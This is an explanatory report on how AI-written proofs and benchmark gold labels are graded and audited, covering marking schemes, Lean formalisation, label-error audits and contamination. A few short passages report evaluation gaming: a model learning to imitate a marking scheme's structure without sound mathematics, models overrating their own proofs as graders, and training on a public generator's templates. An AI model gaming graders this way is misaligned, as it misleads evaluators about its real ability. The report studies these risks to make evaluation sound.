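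Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built the IneqMath benchmark from questions of this type. Medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) wrote its 200 test problems, in which the solver must find either the best constant or the relation between two expressions. One language model judges the final answer, and four more check for conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, harmful rounding and arithmetic errors. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five checks.

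| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Average of 24 models | 43.0% | 5.0% |

The main test limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens, which was too few for some. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 7% of the problems correctly in this test, but 43% of its solutions were fully correct in a separate experiment on 40 of the problems. With higher limits, o3's score levelled off at about 31%.

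Judge errors don't seem to explain most of the drop. On solutions that people had also labelled, three of the four step judges agreed with the human labels at least 91% of the time. The arithmetic judge agreed only 71% of the time, but it failed just 6.8% of the test solutions. Logical gaps were the most common fault, at 85%. But how much justification a proof needs depends partly on convention, so a more lenient grader would have passed more solutions.

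Human graders found a smaller drop on other problems. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 former olympiad contestants mark 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. On 112 competition problems with final answers, the graders checked the reasoning only in solutions that reached the right answer. Requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two had similar final-answer scores.

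The studies also differ on which models reason well. In IneqMath, 57% of o3's right answers had sound steps, compared with 24% of o4-mini's. In the human-graded study, o3 did notably worse than o4-mini. The problems, graders and token limits all differed, so neither result necessarily holds on another benchmark. Developers have since replaced all of these models. OpenAI, for instance, has moved from o3 to GPT-5 and then GPT-6, and these experiments don't show how large the gap between right answers and sound reasoning is for its newer models.

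Human grades contain errors too. Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs in the corpus, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. If each grader errs independently with probability *p*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904,$$

which gives *p* ≈ 5%. But most of the disagreements came from mistakes that one grader had overlooked, and a mistake subtle enough to escape one expert may well escape another. In that case the errors aren't independent, and the true rate is higher than 5%. Models gave the graders little help, since they admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions.

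### What a benchmark can give a grader

Gold labels for proofs come in several forms, which support different checks.

| Gold label | Contents | What a tester can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference proof | A complete solution | Whether the problem is solvable as stated, and roughly how far an attempt got |
| Marking scheme | Points for each part of the argument, with deductions | How much progress an attempt made, and why a grader gave a particular score |
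| Labelled errors | The place or type of each mistake | Whether a grader rejected a proof for the right reason |
| Expert grades | Scores for sample proofs | How closely another grader agrees with experts |

A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows how a marking scheme works. It asks for a proof that a certain polynomial *P* of degree *n* has a nonreal root. The reference proof assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. After a simplification, dividing *P* by the factor for each root in turn gives *n* polynomials of degree *n* − 1. Each must have a zero coefficient in one of the same *n* − 2 positions, so two of them share a position. Dividing *P* by the factors for both of those roots then gives a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row, which is impossible if its roots are all real and distinct.

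The scheme gives 1 point for the simplification, 2 for the shared position, 2 for the consecutive zeros and 2 for the final contradiction. An attempt that stops at the shared position gets at most 3 of the 7 points, and one that only tries particular polynomials gets none. The reference solution proves the last part in two ways, and the scheme accepts either.

### Grading the same proofs with and without help

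Ma and colleagues tested how much these materials improve automatic grading. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions, and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each wrote one proof for every problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. The experts then used these schemes to score all 435 proofs from 0 to 7. When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within one point 87.5% of the time.

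Six models graded the proofs under four conditions. The table gives the average difference from the experts' scores, in points.

| Grader | No help | Reference proof | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
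| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A marking scheme helped all six graders more than a reference proof did. Adding the reference proof to the scheme improved only o3's grading, and that gain was within the margin of error. The other five graded slightly worse with both than with the scheme alone.

Without help, all six models scored proofs too high, by an average of 0.9 to 2.6 points depending on the model. Unaided, o3 overrated weak proofs (0 to 2 points) by 1.7 points on average, but it scored good proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points lower than it did with both materials. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without a reference can't easily judge how much of the solution an attempt has completed.

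Some of the improvement may come from shared conventions, because the experts and the models used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues instead gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its agreement with the experts fell. A different scheme can divide the seven points differently, so a grader's score can change even if its assessment of the mathematics stays the same.

Dekoninck and colleagues found that a reference proof made little difference when graders only had to decide whether a proof was correct. On 292 proofs, access to the official solution changed GPT-5's accuracy from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%. The largest gain among eight models was 4.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The most likely reason the results differ is that graders need to know what a full solution requires to assign partial credit, but can often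 find a false step just by reading it.

Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would be 64% accurate, which is higher than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. GPT-5 came close to the 90.4% agreement between human graders.

Both studies found that models tend to be worse at grading their own proofs. Three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues compared graded their own proofs least accurately. In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average but slightly underrated o3's. A benchmark that uses one model as both contestant and grader may therefore give that model an unfair advantage.

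An imperfect grader can still be useful for choosing between proofs. Ma and colleagues' final system, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 grades, each made with both the reference proof and the grading scheme. It chose one of 16 attempts at each of 29 new problems, and its choices averaged 4.14 points. A perfect selector would have averaged 4.62, and an o3 grader that only answered "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses scores from human experts for its main results, although it also has an automatic grader that receives a reference solution and grading guidelines.

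### Correct proofs that take another route

A grader with a reference proof may mark down a correct proof that uses a different method. In the inequality above, one can divide both sides by √(*ab*) and write *t* for √(*a*/*b*). The claim for *C* = 2 becomes *t* + 1/*t* ≥ 2, and calculus shows that the left side is smallest at *t* = 1. This proof is complete, but a grader who literally applied a scheme with points for writing the difference as a square would give it none.

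Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the scheme as a guide and to give full credit for valid alternatives. They also compared flexible and strict instructions for the models, which were given both the reference and the scheme. Strict instructions raised o3's average error from 0.96 to 1.10 points, and it began to underrate proofs by 0.3 points on average. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, strict instructions reduced the error by about 0.1 points. Both had been too generous, so stricter marking may have helped simply by lowering the scores they gave. The averages don't show what happened to correct but unusual proofs, and a direct test would need to score those separately.

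The opposite mistake also occurs. Ma and colleagues examined proofs that ProofGrader had misjudged and found that it sometimes rewarded a proof for following the marking scheme's structure even though the proof's central claims were false. A model trained to score well with such a grader could learn to imitate the expected structure without doing the mathematics.

### What a formal proof establishes

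Lean and Isabelle are *proof assistants*, programs that check proofs written in a formal language. The author states the theorem formally, and the program checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and theorems it has already checked. It accepts any valid proof, so it doesn't need a reference proof.

In 2025, models were much worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. In a study by Dekoninck and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of a sample from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Goedel-Prover-V2, the best formal model in the study's comparison, solved less than 19% of the full set. Seed-Prover, a more elaborate system, reached 50%. A low formal score could therefore reflect trouble with the formal language as well as with the mathematics.

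The other limitation is that the checker works only with the formal statement. Suppose that someone translates the inequality with an extra condition:

$$\text{for all } a, b > 0:\quad a = b \;\Rightarrow\; a + b \ge 2\sqrt{ab}.$$

Both sides then equal 2*a*, so the proof is trivial. Lean would correctly accept it, although it doesn't prove the original claim. Contradictory premises cause a more extreme form of the same problem, as in Canoğlu and Qara's experiments.

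*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) measures prover acceptance and semantic fidelity separately. An output has *prover acceptance* if the proof assistant accepts it, and *semantic fidelity* if it is also faithful to the source. In their system, DeepSeek V4 Flash translates a problem into formal language and revises the result up to five times. The proof assistant checks the form, while GPT-5.4 mini checks whether the symbols denote the right concepts, whether each statement matches its source sentence, whether anything is missing, and whether the conclusion follows.

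DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the translations and also judged the fidelity of the final outputs. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, Lean accepted 91.4% of the outputs, but only 75.6% were both accepted and judged faithful. On e-SNLI, which contains explanations of everyday inferences, the figures were 99.7% and 63.3%.

Even the lower figure for ProofNet is probably too high. The fidelity judge passed 72.1% of the outputs that human annotators labeled unfaithful. In a sample that people checked for overall correctness, only 60% of the final ProofNet outputs were correct.

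Xu and colleagues also work out when an additional check can do harm. Let *w* be the share of problems for which the system returns a wrong output that passes every check, and *c* the share for which it returns a correct one. A new check rejects a fraction *f* of these correct outputs and misses a fraction *m* of the wrong ones. If the sequence of candidate outputs stays the same, the new share of wrong outputs, *w*′, satisfies

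$$m\,w \;\le\; w' \;\le\; w + c\,f.$$

The lower bound holds because the wrong outputs that the check misses remain. The upper bound allows for the check rejecting a correct output, after which the system tries later candidates and may return a wrong one. With *w* = 10%, *c* = 60%, *m* = 70% and *f* = 5%, *w*′ lies between 7% and 13%. A check that never rejects correct work can't increase *w*, even if it misses most errors. In practice, comparing each statement with its source sentence reduced *w* from 15.2% to 9.0% on ProofNet and from 28.0% to 10.7% on e-SNLI.

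Revisions that satisfy the proof assistant can also change the meaning. In one e-SNLI problem, a revision meant to repair the reasoning added the premise that an individual is human, which wasn't in the source, and the statement check missed it. The system prioritizes progress with the proof assistant, so it sometimes kept a revision even after other checks detected a change in meaning.

Testers could compare the model's formalisation with a gold one, but this raises the problem of alternative routes again, because a single sentence has many faithful translations. Proving the two versions equivalent doesn't by itself show that the model's translation is faithful, because any two proven theorems imply each other. The proof is informative only if it is restricted to simple steps that relate the two statements directly. It is easier for a benchmark to supply the formal statement and ask the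 model only for the proof, since experts can then check the translation once instead of for each answer.

### Research results with no reference proof

Open research problems have no reference proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI states that it has formalised many of the proofs in Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results.

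OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two derived papers. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Experts need a long time to read each paper, so they have to choose which ones to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which was formally verified.

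A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, along with a Lean formalisation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen compared the two and found that the code doesn't match the written argument. Hansen believes the code represents a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof supports the theorem but not the paper's argument, which mathematicians still have to check by reading.

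## Errors in gold labels and the effects of publishing them

The Cambridge team could compare OpenAI's Lean code with its written argument because OpenAI had published both. Gold labels need the same scrutiny because each one is a claim by the benchmark's author and may be wrong. Outsiders can check a label when the benchmark includes the proof, formula or concept values behind it. But model developers can read this material too, and a model trained on the published answers may score well without having the property under test.

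### Rechecking labels by program

Labels are easiest to check when they follow mechanically from other published material. Chen and colleagues rechecked all 7,000 items in JustLogic, their set of synthetic deduction problems, without relying on the generator. A program read each proof tree, confirmed that the tree started from the released premises, and built a truth table, which tries every combination of true and false for the basic statements. In every item the premises were consistent and the conclusion followed from them. Each separate step was also valid. (The paper gives the number of steps as 27,000, but its counts for the seven argument forms add up to 28,000, which is also what 1,000 items of each size from 1 to 7 should contain.)

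The stated label agreed with the truth table for 6,972 items, or 99.6%. Chen and colleagues don't explain the other 28, but their other results suggest a cause. "True" and "false" items ask about the conclusion or its negation, and the conclusion always follows from consistent premises, so those labels should all be right. The 28 are almost certainly items labelled "uncertain" whose statement the premises prove or disprove. Consistent premises can't prove or disprove a basic statement that they never mention, so the generator probably drew a sentence that the argument already used. The generator should exclude such sentences, so either the exclusion sometimes failed or the released items were generated before it was added.

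A truth table can't detect label errors that depend on what the sentences mean. Suppose the premises establish that relics are artifacts, and the statement to judge is "a relic is a kind of artifact". A reader would answer "true", but a program that treats the two sentences as unrelated symbols would confirm the label "uncertain". JustLogic's database of sentences could contain such paraphrases, so the true number of wrong labels may be higher than 28.

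### When two translations agree

A problem written in ordinary language must be translated into formulas before it can be solved with a truth table. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from Chinese logic problems written by undergraduates. AI agents rewrite these problems to make them harder, without solving them. Two other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then separately translate each finished problem into variables and constraints, and logic solvers compute the answers.

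Agreement between the two translations would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Let *e* be the probability that a translation gives a wrong answer, and *q* the probability that two independent wrong answers match. The probability that an agreed answer is wrong is then

$$\frac{e^2 q}{(1-e)^2 + e^2 q}.$$

With *e* = 20% and *q* = 10%, this probability is 0.6%. But if one problem in ten has a sentence that leads both translators to the same misreading and the same wrong answer, the probability rises to about 15%.

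For example, a problem might state that each of two visitors needs a badge or an escort, and ask how many arrangements are possible. Each visitor may have either or both, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements. If both translators take "or" to exclude having both, each solver returns the same wrong answer, 2 × 2 = 4.

Zhang and colleagues therefore audit the translations against the original text:

- Every sentence that matters must correspond to some part of the translation.
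- To find missing rules, a checker takes situations that the translation allows and looks for a sentence that forbids them.
- To find invented rules, it removes one constraint at a time and checks whether the text permits any of the newly allowed situations. In the visitor example, removing the faulty constraint would allow a visitor with both a badge and an escort, which the text permits.

A human logic expert, helped by an AI agent, then reviews the evidence and decides what to correct. Where the two translations had given the same answer, the expert found both correct for 58.7% of questions, corrected both for 27.0%, and judged the text ambiguous for 14.3%. The share of wrong answers was probably lower than 27.0%, because a mistranslated rule doesn't always affect the answer. Where the answers differed, exactly one translation needed correction for 81.1% of questions. Disagreement was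 thus a good sign of an error, but agreement didn't reliably mean the translations were correct. The paper doesn't give group sizes, and its percentages are consistent with groups as small as 63 and 95 questions, so these rates may be imprecise.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shared misreadings may remain. Any that do would favour the two translators, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. These models also had the highest scores on the benchmark's main set, at 77.6% and 74.2%, while the next model scored 57.9%. They may simply be the strongest models, but if both misread a sentence and the expert missed the error, the benchmark would count their misreading as correct and penalise a model that read the sentence correctly.

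### Problems with human annotations

People labelled most of the image datasets used to test concept bottleneck models, and no program can recompute those labels. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on these models published since 2020 and listed the ten datasets that appeared most often. They marked a dataset as noisy if its labels contain annotators' errors or uncertainty, as missing if some concept values were never recorded, and as subjective if its concepts depend on the annotator's judgement.

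| Dataset | Subject | Papers | Noisy | Missing | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 72 | yes | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 22 | yes | yes | no |
| CelebA | Faces | 21 | yes | no | yes |
| SkinCon | Skin lesions | 15 | yes | no | yes |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 10 | no | no | yes |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| OAI | Osteoarthritis | 6 | not checkable | yes | no |
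| PH2 | Melanoma | 4 | no | no | yes |
| CEBaB | Restaurant reviews | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| DTD | Textures | 4 | no | no | yes |

Every dataset has at least one of these problems, and CUB, which has all three, appears in more than half of the papers. The marks don't show how many labels each problem affects. The problems also need different remedies. A second annotator can often catch a slip, but two careful people may still disagree about whether a texture is "blotchy". A missing value is harmless if the tester leaves it out, but becomes an error if the tester reads "not mentioned" as "absent".

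Label errors can look like model errors. Suppose a model identifies a yes-or-no concept with accuracy *a*, and a share *e* of the gold labels are wrong for unrelated reasons. The measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e,$$

because the model also gets credit when it and the label are both wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. Models with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score 86% and 78%, so the difference between them also shrinks. If the errors follow a pattern, a model can do better by learning the pattern than by being right, as happens with CUB's species-level labels and with surrogate labels.

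### Corrected formulas and higher scores

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of label errors in two sets of English sentences paired with logical formulas. Experts wrote FOLIO. GPT-4 generated MALLS, but the dataset's creators described its test set as human-checked. Two reviewers trained in logic examined 275 FOLIO items and 100 MALLS items, each reviewing half and then checking the other's half. They initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, and settled these disagreements by discussion.

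Reviewers judged 42.5% of the FOLIO formulas and 42% of the MALLS formulas wrong. About a quarter of the faulty FOLIO formulas had syntax errors, such as unmatched brackets, and the rest were well formed but didn't match the meaning of their sentences. The reviewers found no errors in a control set of 213 formulas that instructors had already validated with an automatic tool, which suggests that they weren't simply too strict.

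Three models then translated the sentences into logic, and an answer counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the gold formula.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |

On FOLIO, the corrections raised scores by 11 to 23 points and increased Gemma's lead over GPT-4o mini from 2.5 points to 12.7. Almost half of Gemma's apparent errors disappeared. Some of the gain may instead come from the corrected list of predicates and names that the models also received to use in their formulas.

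If 42% of the original MALLS formulas were wrong, a model that translated every sentence correctly could match at most 58% of them. Gemma scored 66.0%, so it must have matched some formulas that the reviewers rejected. It may have made the same mistakes as GPT-4, or the original list of predicates may have led it to those mistakes.

An error in a formula doesn't necessarily affect the task label. Brunello and colleagues corrected only 17 of FOLIO's true, false or unknown labels, which they give as 8.4% of the set. Even this many errors could matter now that models do well. Zhang and colleagues tested three current models on 200 FOLIO problems, and they scored between 84.5% and 86.0%. If 8.4% of the labels in that sample are also wrong, more than half of the models' apparent errors could be annotation errors.

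Ambiguity is harder to correct. In 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items, the sentence allowed several reasonable formulas with different meanings. Even when the gold formula for such an item is defensible, scoring against it can mark another defensible answer wrong. Some concept-induction problems have a similar flaw, since more than one rule fits them.

Brunello and colleagues also tested whether a language model could reduce the work of reviewing. The model judges each formula and proposes a replacement for any it rejects, and people check the items most likely to be wrong. On FOLIO, people had to review fewer than 20% of the formulas for 90% of them to be correct, compared with more than 76% without guidance. People who check only 20% of the items can't fix enough errors to reach 90%, so many of the corrections must have come from the model. Relying on the model's corrections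 is acceptable for cleaning up a dataset, but less so if the same model will later be evaluated on that dataset.

### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath shows how long errors can last when answers are difficult to inspect. The research organisation Epoch AI runs this benchmark of original mathematics problems and keeps most of them private. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or expression, and a script scores the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

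Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before it entered the benchmark. A second review of a random subsample suggested that about one problem in 20 contained an error, a rate Epoch AI compared to those of other major benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and had people check them before changing the scores.

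The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The rate was similar for the main set (128 of 300) and the hardest problems (19 of 50). The earlier estimate of one in 20 may have used a narrower definition of error or an earlier version of the set, but these differences are unlikely to explain why the new rate is eight times as high. Reviewers who follow the author's own solution may accept a faulty step in it.

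backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. People who used the old version to compare models were therefore not badly misled. Those who took the unsolved share as a measure of what models couldn't do were, because some of those problems had no correct answer on file.

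Outsiders could have found few of these errors because they could see only a few of the problems. FOLIO's formulas were public, so a separate group could audit them. But publishing data doesn't guarantee that anyone will audit it. FOLIO had been available since 2022, and other researchers had noticed errors, but Brunello and colleagues were the first to count them systematically.

### How to publish labels without spoiling the test

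The argument for keeping gold labels secret is that publishing them risks *contamination*, which occurs when a model trains on a benchmark's test items or answers. This can happen by accident because developers collect training text from the web. A contaminated model may answer correctly only because it has memorised the answer. Publishing gold derivations adds to the problem, because a model that has memorised them can produce the right steps as well as the right label.

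Releasing everything allows the fullest audit, since anyone can rerun the truth tables for JustLogic or dispute a formula in FOLIO. But it also gives the least protection against test data ending up in training sets, so a high score on an old public test set is hard to interpret without knowing what the model trained on.

FrontierMath's unpublished problems are not equally private for every developer. Epoch has published 12 problems and reports most scores on the rest, but it discloses that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark's development, has exclusive access to a subset. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on those problems. Publishing a small random sample would at least allow outsiders to estimate the error rate, though somebody would still have to spend hours on each problem. If 42% of problems are faulty, the chance that 12 randomly chosen ones are all sound is 0.58¹², or about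 0.1%. At the earlier estimate of 5%, it would be 54%.

A third option is to delay the release until the benchmark is no longer in use. This protects the scores while people still rely on them, but it postpones the audit, so a wrong label can distort comparisons for the whole period. The owner can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the labels at the start so that readers can later confirm that nobody changed them. Alternatively, the owner can publish the labels immediately in encrypted form, which web crawlers can't read, and give the key to anyone who wants to check them. This prevents accidental contamination but not deliberate training on the labels, and it stops working if anyone posts a readable copy elsewhere.

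Some benchmarks avoid the problem by using questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI has collected 68 open mathematics problems for FrontierMath Erdős, in which Lean checks the models' proofs. Epoch AI records the date of each solution as it appears. It reports that 17 problems now have solutions, all of which appeared after the developers' published training cutoffs for every model it has evaluated. The formal statements still need checking, however. AI wrote 18 of them, and Epoch AI warns that they may contain errors.

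### Fresh items from a public generator

Another option for synthetic benchmarks is to publish the generator and test models on new items. Outsiders can inspect the code and audit as many examples as they like, but the test items aren't generated until the day of the test. Chen and colleagues recommend this for JustLogic if its test set leaks. It solves the problem of memorised answers, but they point out that a developer could still train a model on the generator's templates and patterns instead of on deduction. LLMEval, the group behind another Chinese logic benchmark, makes the same criticism of tests generated from formulas.

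JustLogic itself shows how much a model can gain this way. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in the statements being judged, without the premises. It labelled 63.2% of the test items correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing, because the generator words "uncertain" statements differently from the others. New items from the same generator would have the same weakness. Likewise, the vision-language model trained on generated images of three handwritten bits did well on new three-bit images but not on five-bit ones.

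The published proof trees and symbols help measure this effect. Chen and colleagues rescored every model on the items that their best shortcut rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5 fell from 88.8% to 83.2% and DeepSeek R1 from 80.9% to 66.2%, while the human participants rose from 73.0% to 77.8%. Part of DeepSeek R1's fall comes from the type of item, because the rule fails mainly on true and false items, and DeepSeek R1 scored only 74.2% on those overall.

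A tester can also change the generator after publishing it. If the new proofs are longer, a lower score could mean either that the model had learned the old templates or that the problems were harder. Chen and colleagues tried a smaller change, adding "and" to a generator that had used only "not", "or" and "if". They compared 350 problems containing "and" with matched problems of the same length without it. Across six models, accuracy was an average of 1.0 point lower on the problems with "and", within the margin of error. Since the new word hardly affects difficulty, a tester could leave it out of the published generator and add it only for the test. A much larger drop would then suggest that a model had learned the published templates.
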